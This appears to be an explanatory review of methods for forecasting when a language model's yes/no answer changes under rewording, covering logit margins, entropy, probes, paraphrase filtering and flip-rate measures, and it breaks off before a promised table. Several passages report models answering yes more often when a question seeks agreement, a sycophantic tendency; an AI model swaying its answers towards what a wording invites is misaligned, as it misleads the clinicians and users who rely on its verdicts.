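# Predicting when a language model's yes/no answer will change under paraphrase, from its internal signals

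## What a flip is and what a forecaster can read

A flip is a change in a language model's yes/no answer between two wordings of the same question. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of reworded questions about chest X-rays, lists several flips by MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google that takes an image and a text question. For one image, the model answered yes to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" but no to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?" Collapsed lung is the everyday name for a pneumothorax, so one of the answers must be wrong.

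A clinician who asks once sees only one of these replies, and a bare "yes" doesn't show that another wording would have produced "no". Two clinicians with the same patient could get opposite answers. Asking the model every question in several wordings would expose the problem, but it would require several extra runs per question, even when the answer would never have changed. A forecaster can warn of a flip with less computation. It turns signals from inside the model into a risk score, which a hospital can use to send the risky answers to a second reader.

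Text-only models also flip. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested open and commercial language models on yes/no questions. Many of the models became more likely to answer yes when the question included an expression seeking agreement, and they were especially vulnerable when a word was replaced with its antonym.

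### From a prompt to a yes or a no

These models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Images are also converted to tokens, and MedGemma-4B receives each X-ray as 256 of them. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from other positions into each vector, so the vector at "evidence" can include information from "radiographic". A small network then processes each vector separately. Both operations add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

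A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main open model in *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026), has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. Forecasters usually use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Text tokens in these models receive information only from earlier tokens, so only the last position can draw on the whole question. The model also computes the first token of its reply from that position.

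After the final layer the model compares this hidden state with one stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a raw score, the logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token. For a yes/no question only two logits matter, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$. If the model must choose between these two words, the probability of yes is

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})}}.$$

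Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, compare one "yes" token with one "no" token in MedGemma-4B and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Since "Yes" and "yes" can be separate tokens, a researcher may prefer to compare two groups of tokens. *FLIP* (2026), a method for adjusting final hidden states, sums the exponentials of the logits in each group, then takes the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. Its name is an acronym and doesn't refer to changed answers.

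The answer margin is the logit of the chosen answer minus the logit of the next-highest answer. With two answers, it is the absolute difference between their logits. A margin of 0 then means a probability of 50% for each answer, a margin of 1 means 73% for the chosen answer, and a margin of 2.75 means 94%. Studies of multiple-choice questions often use a similar measure. For example, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, subtract the strongest wrong option's logit from the correct option's logit. Their measure equals the answer margin when the model is right but is negative when the model is wrong.

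A flip is a change of sign in the logit margin, $z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$. If the margin is +0.8 for one wording and a paraphrase lowers it by 1.1, the new margin is −0.3 and the answer changes from yes to no. If the margin for another question is +4.0 and a paraphrase lowers it by 3.0, the answer is still yes, although the shift was almost three times as large. Whether a flip occurs therefore depends on both the original margin and the size and direction of the shift. Running the original question once gives the margin exactly, but the shift has to be predicted because the paraphrase has not been run. Internal signals are worth using only if they carry information about the shift that the margin lacks.

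### What does not count as a flip

*PSF-Med* supplies a formal definition. Let $M(q)$ be the model's answer to question $q$, and $P(q)$ a set of paraphrases of that question. Then

$$\text{Flip}(M, q) = 1 \text{ if } M(p) \neq M(q) \text{ for at least one } p \text{ in } P(q),$$

and 0 otherwise. The definition is short, but it gives a useful label only if the experimenter has ruled out other reasons for a changed answer.

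Random sampling is one of them, since chat systems commonly draw each token at random according to its probability. A model that gives yes a probability of 60% will then give different answers in 48% of pairs of runs on the same prompt. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (Ahn and Yin, 2025) calls this randomness inconsistency and distinguishes it from paraphrase inconsistency. The usual remedy is deterministic decoding, in which the model always emits the highest-scoring token. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it so that differences in answers can be attributed to wording. Deterministic decoding may not remove all noise. Ahn and Yin cite an experiment by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on identical inputs varied by up to 10% even under deterministic settings, so it is sensible to run the original wording twice before counting flips.

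A flip is also different from a wrong answer. The formula above doesn't use the correct answers, so a model can be stable and wrong. A model that always said yes would never flip, but it would be wrong whenever the finding was absent. In a less extreme case from *PSF-Med*, MedGemma-27B flipped less often than the smaller 4B model on questions about whether a finding was present. But 85% of its answers to these questions stayed the same when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank image, so part of its consistency may come from language patterns rather than the image. Conversely, the original MedGemma-4B in the *Predictive Entropy* study correctly answered 78.7% of questions from PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection, but flipped on 74% of them.

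Average accuracy can completely hide this sort of instability. Faghih and colleagues graded free-form answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote across the paraphrases. But the grade under the original wording differed from the majority grade for 23% of the questions, with losses on some questions cancelling gains on others.

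A rewording can also change what a question means. "Is there an effusion?" and "Can you rule out an effusion?" look like variants of one question, but a clinician who answers yes to one should answer no to the other. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore treat such a rewrite as a change of task. Ahn and Yin study a related reversal by asking a model which of several options are correct and then which are incorrect. GPT-4 picked option C in reply to one prompt and included C in its reply to the other. This is a contradiction, but a naive comparison of the replies would misread it because the prompts are not paraphrases. Checking that a rewording keeps the question's meaning takes a lot of work, and a forecaster trained on unchecked rewrites may learn to detect changed questions instead of unstable answers.

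A true flip also does not show that the model's assessment has changed. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) attributes shifts in moral verdicts to answer order and question phrasing, not to shifts in moral judgment.

A change in wording can also shift a model's probabilities without flipping its answer. *All or None* (2024), a mathematical study of how language models represent text, sets a stricter standard, under which a model treats two questions as paraphrases only if it gives similar probabilities to the matching replies. Mishra and colleagues measure departures from a similar standard. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the kinetic energy of an object and mentioned an irrelevant detail, the area of the laboratory floor. The model gave the correct 36.0 joules for all four floor areas, but its log-probability for that answer fell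 by 1.03 between the smallest floor and the largest, which cut the probability to about a third of its earlier value. Their forecaster predicts such drops, so its success is only indirect evidence about flips.

### Forecasting from one prompt or from a pair

A one-prompt forecast uses a single wording to predict whether the answer will flip, before anyone has run a paraphrase. This can save model runs, because observing sensitivity to wording directly takes several runs per question. The PadChest questions come with about five paraphrases each, so checking 1,000 questions directly would take about 6,000 runs. A forecaster that used only the original wordings and flagged a fifth of the questions for checking would need 1,000 runs for the original wordings and about 1,000 more for the paraphrases of the flagged questions, but it would miss any flips among the rest.

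Such a forecast estimates how easily the answer to a question flips under the kinds of rewording used to create its training labels. It cannot account for the exact words the next user will choose, and the labels may fit poorly when real users phrase things differently. Mishra and colleagues use the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so a system could issue a warning before the model generates any of its answer.

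A paired forecast uses hidden states from both the original question and the rewrite. Hu and colleagues built one to predict when a model would switch from the correct option to a wrong one on four-option multiple-choice questions. It uses the margin on the original question and the distance between the two hidden states at two depths, which are layers 52 and 54 in the 64-layer Qwen3-32B. This saves little computation, because the rewrite has already passed through more than four fifths of the model by then, and running the last ten layers would reveal the new answer.

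The paired approach is more useful for explanation. Hu and colleagues start from the observation that one rewrite can change an answer while another causes a larger internal change but leaves the answer the same. With both sets of hidden states, a researcher can examine where the two computations diverge and whether later layers enlarge or shrink the difference. The researcher can also use a paired score to rank rewrites for closer study. High accuracy on the paired task should not count as evidence that the same model's flips are predictable from one prompt, because the paired forecaster also has access to the rewording.

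### The signals

Output scores, meaning the answer margin and quantities derived from it, take the least compute to obtain. One such quantity is entropy, which is highest when yes and no are equally likely. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on hidden states to predict a label such as "this question flips". A lens is a fixed map that turns an intermediate hidden state into scores over the vocabulary, showing which answer is ahead at that layer. In *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, such layer-by-layer readings are uncertain in the early layers and converge in the deeper ones. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) applies a lens to five wordings of one counting instruction, to which the same model answered 14, 8 or 10 depending on the wording.

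A gradient measures how fast an output score changes when an input or hidden state changes slightly, which shows which small changes would reduce the margin fastest. Displacement is the difference between the hidden states of the original and the rewrite at the same layer. Gain is the size of that difference after a block of layers divided by its size before the block. Learned features are directions in the hidden states that researchers extract with a separate network, in the hope that each represents something recognisable. For example, one feature that Sadanandan and Behzadan examined in MedGemma-4B is strongly active on formal clinical phrasing and almost inactive on casual phrasing. Displacement and gain require both wordings, while the other signals can be measured from one, although researchers often compare them across a pair.

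### Scoring a forecaster

Most studies grade their forecasters by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For flips, this is the chance that a randomly chosen flip receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stable case. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies the same definition to correct and incorrect answers, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

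| Question | Risk score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | flip |
| B | 0.6 | stable |
| C | 0.4 | flip |
| D | 0.3 | stable |
| E | 0.1 | stable |

Pairing each of the two flips with each of the three stable cases gives six pairs. Question A outranks all three stable cases. Question C outranks D and E but falls below B. The forecaster orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half correct.

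AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave it at 0.83, so it does not show whether a risk score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a flip. It also does not show where to set the threshold for an alarm. A threshold of 0.5 would catch A, miss C and raise a false alarm on B.

The AUROC also doesn't reflect the base rate, which is the share of cases that flip. If each stable case in the table stood for a hundred similar ones, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the alarm at 0.5 would raise a hundred false alarms while catching one flip. The AUROC can even be higher when a model gives the same answer to most questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that LLaVA-RAD, another radiology model, answered yes to 89.6% of the PadChest questions before fine-tuning. They explain that such a model rarely flips, and that its few flips fall on its least confident answers,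 so they are easy to detect from entropy. The AUROC for predicting its flips was 0.95, but they judged the model clinically unhelpful.

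## Building a set of paraphrases and labelling the flips

Training a forecaster requires examples, so an experimenter first has to find out which questions get different answers when reworded. The experimenter writes several rewordings of each question, discards those that change its meaning, reads a yes or no from each of the model's replies and compares the answers. A mistake at any of these steps ends up in the labels. Work of this kind goes back to ParaRel (2021), a collection of reworded factual statements that Elazar and colleagues used to test the consistency of language models.

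### Writing the rewordings

Fixed rewriting rules let us identify which kind of change caused a flip. Takayama and colleagues use four such rules. Given "Is a whale a large animal?", they could replace a word with a synonym ("Is a whale a big animal?"), replace a word with its antonym ("Is a whale a small animal?"), add an expression that seeks agreement ("A whale is a large animal, right?"), or add a stronger one ("A whale is a large animal, don't you agree?"). Some of the models' sensitivity to these changes was already present after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and later training did not fully remove it. In an earlier study, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (2025), Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before and after a rewrite, and found that a few worked examples in the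 prompt reduced the inconsistency.

Pushing harder for agreement can produce fewer yeses. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models on statements ending in a short tag. In 103 of them, a tentative "maybe?" drew more agreement than a confident "right?", by 27.3 percentage points on average. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "right?" than with a neutral question, but 14 points more often with "maybe?". The direction of the effect also varies between model families. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) examined 14 models that grade other models' work and found that Llama models tended to agree with a framed statement, while OpenAI's GPT models leaned towards rejecting it. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a general bias towards "no". The direction of each flip, yes to no or no to yes, is therefore worth recording.

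Rules produce few kinds of rewording, so most large datasets use a language model to write paraphrases. Sadanandan and Behzadan had GPT-4 reword each X-ray question five or six times, changing its vocabulary, sentence structure, negation, scope or level of detail. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini and discarded any candidate that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since a nearly identical sentence tests very little.

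Some experimenters leave out negation because it so easily changes the meaning. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, told GPT-4o mini to avoid it when writing five paraphrases of each multiple-choice question. This is safer, but it may remove the wordings that cause the most flips. In *PSF-Med*, changes to the framing of presence or absence, such as turning "Is there X?" into "Can X be identified?", had flip rates of 25–35%, compared with 10–15% for changes of sentence structure and 6–8% for synonyms. These differences were larger than those between most of the models. The order may be different for other tasks. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which measured accuracy instead of flips, found that changes of vocabulary lowered scores consistently while changes of syntax had uneven effects.

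### Checking that the meaning survives

One check that takes little compute is to compare sentence embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a separate model computes for a whole sentence, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. Sadanandan and Behzadan used BioClinicalBERT, a small language model for clinical text, and set a similarity threshold of 0.90. They chose this threshold after two annotators inspected 100 pairs and judged those above it to be equivalent, with 94% agreement.

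A question with the opposite meaning can also pass such a threshold. For example, suppose a simple embedding just counts words. Replacing "present" with "absent" in "Is a pleural effusion present at the left lung base in this radiograph?" leaves 12 of the 13 words unchanged, so the cosine similarity between the two questions is 12/13, or 0.92. "Does this film show fluid around the left lung base?" keeps the meaning but shares only five words with the original and scores 0.44, so the filter would discard this paraphrase and keep the reversed question.

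Learned embeddings capture many synonyms and would give the second rewrite a much higher score. They are less reliable at separating opposites, because a reversed question is still about the same organ and finding. Negation-related rewrites in *PSF-Med* had the largest average distance from their originals, 0.274. For vectors of length 1, a distance $d$ corresponds to a cosine similarity of $1 - d^2/2$, so the similarity here is 0.96, far above the threshold. Those rewrites had already passed the filters, so this is evidence only that negation wording moves an embedding very little. Sadanandan and Behzadan also use a phrase search to exclude pairs in which one question asks about presence ("evidence of", "visible") and the other about exclusion ("rule out", "absent").

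Researchers can restrict the vocabulary before writing any paraphrases. *BiAxisBias* (2026) uses five wordings to ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and bans words such as "accurate", "true" and "acceptable" from all five. A model can agree with a statement that it would not call accurate, so one such word could turn a question about agreement into a question about fact.

The most direct check is to ask whether two questions must have the same answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan had GPT-5-mini keep a rewrite only if it would have the same answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. The judge has to test this in both directions. A yes to "Is there a large effusion?" guarantees a yes to "Is there an effusion?", but if the effusion is small, the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes. Faghih and colleagues combine a language-model judge with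 a separate classifier that tests both directions. Human annotators then checked about 1,250 of their pairs, with 92–98% agreement depending on the dataset. A solver can prove that two wordings of a logic problem are equivalent, but there is no such proof for clinical questions.

Even a small share of rewrites that change the meaning can make many flip labels wrong, because these rewrites are more likely than true paraphrases to change the answer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rechecked 500 of the *PSF-Med* pairs, it disagreed with GPT-5-mini on 42. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 retained rewrites had changed the meaning, and a model rightly changed its answer on half of those 50. At a measured flip rate of 6.7%, the 1,000 rewrites would produce 67 flips. Of these, 25 would be correct responses to a different question, so more than a third of the positive labels would be false.

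For this reason, anyone who trains a forecaster on the *PSF-Med* dataset should inspect its negation rewrites by hand. *PSF-Med* reports that the judge rejected 93.3% of them, but its table of retained paraphrases lists 16,714 under "negation pattern". These figures can't describe the same category, because GPT-4 would have had to write about 250,000 negation rewrites for that many to survive, and six rewrites per question come to only about 161,000 of all types.

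### When the question asks for the opposite

An antonym rewrite reverses the correct answer, so the experimenter has to reverse the model's answer to it before comparing it with the answer to the original question. For example, a model that answers yes to "Is 7 an odd number?" should answer no to "Is 7 an even number?" Comparing the unreversed answers would label this consistent pair a flip, and it would label a model stable if it contradicted itself by answering yes to both questions. If the label comes from logits, the experimenter multiplies the margin for the antonym question, $z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$, by −1.

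Reversal is valid only when the two words together cover every case. Every whole number is odd or even, but lukewarm water is neither hot nor cold. A model can correctly answer no to both "Is the water hot?" and "Is the water cold?", and reversing one answer would wrongly label the pair a flip. Negated questions are also a problem because it is unclear whether "no" to "Don't you agree that...?" expresses disagreement or confirms the negative. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* includes this wording but treats the result as ambiguous.

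A related test applies the same idea to probabilities. A model that gives a claim a 70% chance of being true should give it a 30% chance of being false. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, studied three small open models in simulated discussions, in which each simulated participant sees its own earlier probability and those of its neighbours and then reports a new one. They replaced the claim with its opposite, converted every probability in the prompt to match, and measured

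$$\delta = q(\text{claim}) + q(\text{opposite}) - 1,$$

where $q$ is the reported probability. A consistent model has $\delta = 0$. Across 2,304 cases from a running simulation, the two reports from Qwen3-4B added up to 1.18 on average.

Imel and Qi then built 24 artificial worlds with two possible outcomes each, such as a token that is either red or blue. In all three models, the discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the change caused by a same-meaning paraphrase. Difficulty with the word "not" cannot fully explain this, since "the token is blue" contains no negation. An explicit negation increased the discrepancy for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B but reduced it for Gemma-3-4B.

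This complement test does not count flips, because a model can fail it without changing its answer. If the model reports 0.9 for a claim and 0.3 for its opposite, the two add up to 1.2, but the model favours the claim both times. If it reports 0.7 and 0.6, it favours both the claim and its opposite, which would be a flip in yes/no form. The results still suggest reporting antonym questions separately from paraphrases in flip datasets, because the flip rate in a mixed set could depend mainly on how many antonym questions the experimenter included.

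### Reading a yes or a no

An experimenter can take the answer from the first token's logits or from the finished text. The logits give an answer and an answer margin after a single pass through the model, without random sampling. Lunardi and colleagues use a similar method for multiple-choice questions, taking the most probable token as the model's choice.

Comparing only the yes and no logits always produces an answer, even when the model is about to write something else. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 2%, "No" 1% and "The" 90%. The margin between yes and no is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which looks like a 67% preference for yes. But the reply will probably begin with "The" and could go on to support either answer. It helps to record the combined probability of the yes and no tokens and set aside wordings for which it is low. Many prompts also ask for a one-word reply. Comparing these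 logits is unsuitable for models that write out their reasoning first, because their answer comes at the end.

Parsing the text captures what a user would read. Sadanandan and Behzadan search each reply for affirmative terms such as "present" and negative terms such as "absent", and fall back on the first token if the search fails. A parser like this can misread negated terms, since "not visible" contains "visible". They exclude replies with mixed signals, such as "Yes, there is no pneumothorax". For all reasons combined, they excluded between 3.2% of responses for MedGemma-4B and 8.7% for RadFM, another radiology model. Most of the excluded replies from MedGemma-4B and MedGemma-27B contained hedges such as "possibly", while most of those from LLaVA-Rad were refusals.

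These exclusions can bias the labels. A hedged reply may come from a question on which yes and no are almost equally likely, and such questions flip easily. If the original gets "yes" and a paraphrase gets "possibly", the wording has changed the reply but the protocol records no flip. Exclusions also affect many questions. If 8.7% of replies are unusable and they fall at random, 37% of questions with five wordings lose at least one reply. An experimenter can show how much this matters by reporting the flip rate twice, once without hedged replies and once with them counted as a third answer, "unclear".

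Even a clear "no" can have more than one cause. Huang points out that "no" is a verdict, a particular token and, in prompts that end with "yes or no", the last option. A model that favours the last option would give the same answer as one that rejects the claim. Keeping the options in the same order in every paraphrase prevents changes in order from causing flips, and a second run with "no or yes" shows whether the same questions still flip.

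It is best to collect both the logits and the generated text for a forecaster. A simple baseline needs the margin from the logits, and the text shows whether that margin matches the answer a user receives.

### From answers to labels

Suppose a model gives these answers to one question in six wordings:

| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Original | yes |
| Paraphrase 1 | yes |
| Paraphrase 2 | no |
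| Paraphrase 3 | yes |
| Paraphrase 4 | no |
| Paraphrase 5 | yes |

The any-flip rate is the share of questions that flip under the *PSF-Med* definition. This question counts as 1 because the model answers paraphrases 2 and 4 differently from the original.

The pairwise disagreement rate is the share of all pairs of wordings with different answers. With $a$ yeses and $b$ noes among $n$ wordings, it is

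$$\frac{ab}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{4 \times 2}{15} \approx 0.53.$$

The majority mismatch rate, which Faghih and colleagues use, is the share of questions for which the original answer differs from the most common one. Here both are yes, so this question counts as 0. The same six answers give 1, 0.53 or 0, depending on which of the three measures is used. A fourth measure, the per-paraphrase flip rate, is the share of paraphrases whose answer differs from the original answer, which is 2/5 here.

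If paraphrase 2 were the original, the majority mismatch would rise from 0 to 1 and the per-paraphrase rate from 2/5 to 4/5, but the any-flip label and the pairwise rate would not change. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe their any-flip measure as asymmetric because it compares every paraphrase with one designated original. They checked it against a symmetric pairwise rate on 500 questions, and the two had a correlation of 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order. For a single question, though, the any-flip label doesn't depend on which wording is the original, because if the answers are not all the same, at least one must differ from the original's answer.

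Summaries of agreement can understate instability. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used five versions of a prompt that asked models to judge posts from online forums. Four of the five usually agreed, and the paper calls the judgments relatively stable. But a post with four matching judgments and one that differs has an any-flip label of 1 and a pairwise disagreement of 4/10.

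A paired forecast needs a label for each pair of original and paraphrase, while a one-prompt forecast needs one for each question. With the any-flip label, a question with more paraphrases has more chances to be labelled a flip. After filtering, *PSF-Med* has an average of 2.7 paraphrases per question for MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from Boston, and 4.0 for PadChest. A forecaster trained on both could learn to give PadChest questions a higher risk just because they have more paraphrases. Using the same number of paraphrases for every question avoids this, as does predicting the share of paraphrases that flip the answer.

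### Why published rates differ

Recent studies report very different amounts of instability:

| Study | Task | What counts as a change | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | Yes/no questions on X-rays | A paraphrase gets a different answer from the original | 3.3–36.8% |
| *BiAxisBias* | Agreement with statements | Two wordings get different answers | 7.0% |
| Faghih and colleagues | Facts and mathematics, open answers | The original's grade differs from the majority grade | 1.8–23.3% |
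| Faghih and colleagues | Facts and mathematics, open answers | The wordings get at least two different grades | 4.2–47.6% |

The bottom two rows come from the same replies, so the choice of measure alone can double the highest rate. These rows also measure changes in grades, such as from correct to incorrect, so a model that gave a different wrong answer to each wording would count as stable.

Random variation between runs raises some of the rates. In *BiAxisBias*, two identical calls to a model disagreed 4.17% of the time, compared with 7.00% for two different wordings, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording could be noise. With three calls of each kind, different wordings added 4.25 percentage points of disagreement. The 95% interval for this difference excludes zero if each combination of model and statement is treated as a separate case, but includes zero if the cases are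 grouped by the eight models. Small models can be much noisier. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) found that they typically answered only 50–85% of multiple-choice questions consistently when asked each one repeatedly.

Flip rates also depend on the choice of questions. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had flip rates of 19.3% and 22.8% on the Boston X-rays, but Sadanandan and Behzadan gave them only the 500 questions that had caused the most flips across models. These rates are not comparable with MedGemma-4B's 6.7% on the full set. A model can also have a low rate because it rarely answers. Llama-3.1-8B's grade varied on only 4.2% of questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with 29.7% for the far more capable GPT-4.1. Llama-3.1-8B had declined to attempt 95% of a subset of those questions.

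Larger models tend to be more consistent. Among the Qwen3 models that Faghih and colleagues tested on grade-school mathematics problems, the majority mismatch rate fell from 17.7% for the smallest to 4.1% for the largest. Letting the models reason at length before answering also helped but did not remove the problem. Most of the models in the table are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe the strongest current systems.

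The results for one model show how much the method matters. Sadanandan and Behzadan give three flip rates for MedGemma-4B on PadChest: 13.1% in the main results of *PSF-Med*, 42.4% in a later experiment in the same paper, and 74% in their *Predictive Entropy* study. The first is a per-paraphrase rate. If each of four paraphrases had an independent 13.1% chance of changing the answer, the any-flip rate would be

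$$1 - (1 - 0.131)^4 \approx 43\%,$$

which is very close to the second figure. This is only a plausible explanation, because the later experiment used 3,812 questions instead of 14,935, and flips of the same question are unlikely to be independent. The same calculation with five paraphrases gives 50%, so the number of paraphrases can't account for the 74%. Some of that difference probably comes from the rewrites themselves or from the way of reading the answer.

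## Forecasts from the output alone, and the cost of asking again

Any forecaster that uses hidden states has to predict flips better than the answer margin (the difference between the yes and no logits), because the margin needs no training data. The model computes both logits from its final hidden state, so a probe on that state can reach a respectable AUROC just by relearning the margin.

### How the margin predicts a flip

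Suppose a model gives "yes" a logit of 2.1 and "no" a logit of 1.3. It answers yes with a margin of 0.8, and the probability of yes is 0.69. Suppose also that a paraphrase shifts the margin by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The answer flips if the shift is below −0.8, which has a probability of about 0.21.

For a margin $m$ and shifts with standard deviation $s$, the chance that one paraphrase flips the answer is

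$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-m/s),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. If $k$ paraphrases have independent shifts, the chance of at least one flip is $1 - \Phi(m/s)^k$. With $s = 1$, this gives:

| Margin | Probability of the chosen answer | One paraphrase flips it | At least one of five flips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
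| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

The shifts are unlikely to be independent, because all paraphrases of a question share its subject and difficulty. If every pair of shifts had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one flip in five at a margin of 0.8 would fall from 0.70 to about 0.51. If all five shifts were identical, the chance would be 0.21, the same as for one paraphrase.

The average shift may not be zero either, because a phrase that invites agreement can push most answers towards yes. If it adds 0.5 to the yes logit on average, a "yes" with a margin of 0.8 flips 10% of the time, but a "no" with the same margin flips 38% of the time. A good baseline therefore includes the direction of the answer as well as the size of the margin.

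The most important assumption for internal methods is that $s$ is the same for every question. At a margin of 0.8, the flip risk is 0.4% if $s$ is 0.3 and 34% if $s$ is 2. If $s$ were constant and the average shift were zero, the margin would rank questions as well as any signal could, and there would be no reason to look inside the model.

### Entropy and the baseline to beat

Many studies report token entropy instead of the margin. For two answers with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it is

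$$H = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Entropy falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.62 at a margin of 0.8 and 0.19 at a margin of 3. Its derivative with respect to the margin is $dH/dm = -m\,p(1-p)$, which is negative for every positive margin. A larger margin therefore always means lower entropy, so the two rank yes/no questions identically and have the same AUROC.

This equivalence fails with three or more answers. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 have a smaller margin than 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27, which suggests a higher risk, but they have a lower entropy, which suggests a lower risk.

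Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how well entropy predicts real yes/no flips. They used a version of MedGemma-4B they had fine-tuned for accuracy and consistency, which reduced its flip rate on PadChest to 13%. Entropy from one run predicted the remaining flips with an AUROC of 0.823 (95% interval 0.778–0.864). The AUROC was 0.821 on a smaller set of Boston X-rays and 0.83 for a fine-tuned LLaVA-RAD on PadChest. Leaving out the rewrites that changed the task or added a negation made almost no difference, but removed only ten of the 114 flips.

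An internal method should therefore be compared with an AUROC of about 0.82, not with the chance level of 0.5. An AUROC of 1 may be unattainable, since a question with a 21% flip risk will sometimes flip and sometimes not.

The pattern is similar when the wording stays the same but the spelling gets worse. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, removed apostrophes and accents from French questions or added typing errors. The questions had two to five possible answers. For each of six models, they divided the correctly answered questions into four groups by the gap between the two highest probabilities. In every model, the group with the smallest gaps had the most answers turn incorrect, and the rate rose with the number of edits. These edits are not paraphrases, and the count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.

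Yu and colleagues also found that, at the same confidence, a model can be less accurate on heavily edited questions than on the originals. When Qwen3-14B gave its answer a probability of around 46%, it was right 51% of the time on the original questions but only 34% of the time on the edited ones.

### Why repeating one wording can miss a flip

For a one-word answer, asking the same question many times reveals no more about the answer's stability than running the model once. Repeated sampling only estimates the probability of yes, which the logits from a single run give exactly.

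Suppose the original wording has a margin of 4 in favour of yes. The probability of yes is then 98%, and there is a 70% chance that 20 samples will all be yes. If a paraphrase moves the margin by 5 towards no, the model will answer no to that paraphrase 73% of the time. More samples of the original wording would give no information about this shift. Faghih and colleagues found conflicting grades across paraphrases even with deterministic decoding, where repeated runs of the same wording would normally be identical.

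Randomly varying the model did not help much either. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the fine-tuned MedGemma ten times with a random 5% of the fine-tuned component's inputs switched off, and separately averaged five models fine-tuned from different random starts. They measured how well each method detected wrong answers, not flips. On PadChest, one ordinary run had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.856 for the ten runs and 0.751 for the five models. The ten runs were nearly identical, so this was a weak test. Averaging improved results on the Boston X-rays, which came from the same collection as the training data.

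### Forecasts for models that reason first

The margin at the answer token is less useful when a model writes out its reasoning first. By the time the model answers, its reasoning may have made one option almost certain, even if another run would have reached the opposite answer.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a separate model to predict such differences. Their Behavior Forecaster starts as a copy of the reasoning model. It reads one prompt together with the reasoning and answer that followed, and outputs a score in a single pass. They trained one version for each of two outcomes.

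Rerun consistency is the chance that another run on the same prompt would give the same answer. It was estimated by running each prompt ten times with random sampling and labeling each run with the share of the other nine that agreed with it. If seven runs answered "true", each of those seven got a label of 6/9.

Counterfactual sensitivity measures how much an answer depends on one part of the prompt, such as a piece of evidence. They deleted that part, ran the model another ten times and calculated

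$$\frac{c_{\text{original}} - c_{\text{deleted}}}{c_{\text{original}}},$$

where each $c$ is the share of runs that gave the original answer. Negative values count as 0. If the share falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the label is 0.67. They kept only prompts for which at least 70% of the original runs agreed, so that ordinary randomness would not dominate the labels. A study of paraphrase flips in reasoning models would need a similar precaution.

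Levy and colleagues compared the forecaster with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning and were asked to predict each outcome. They also tested two simple signals from the answer tokens, which they call single-location probes, though neither is trained. The signal for rerun consistency was the average log-probability of the final answer, and the signal for counterfactual sensitivity was the attention from the answer to each part of the prompt. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the predictions with the order of the labels. A value of 1 means the orders match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

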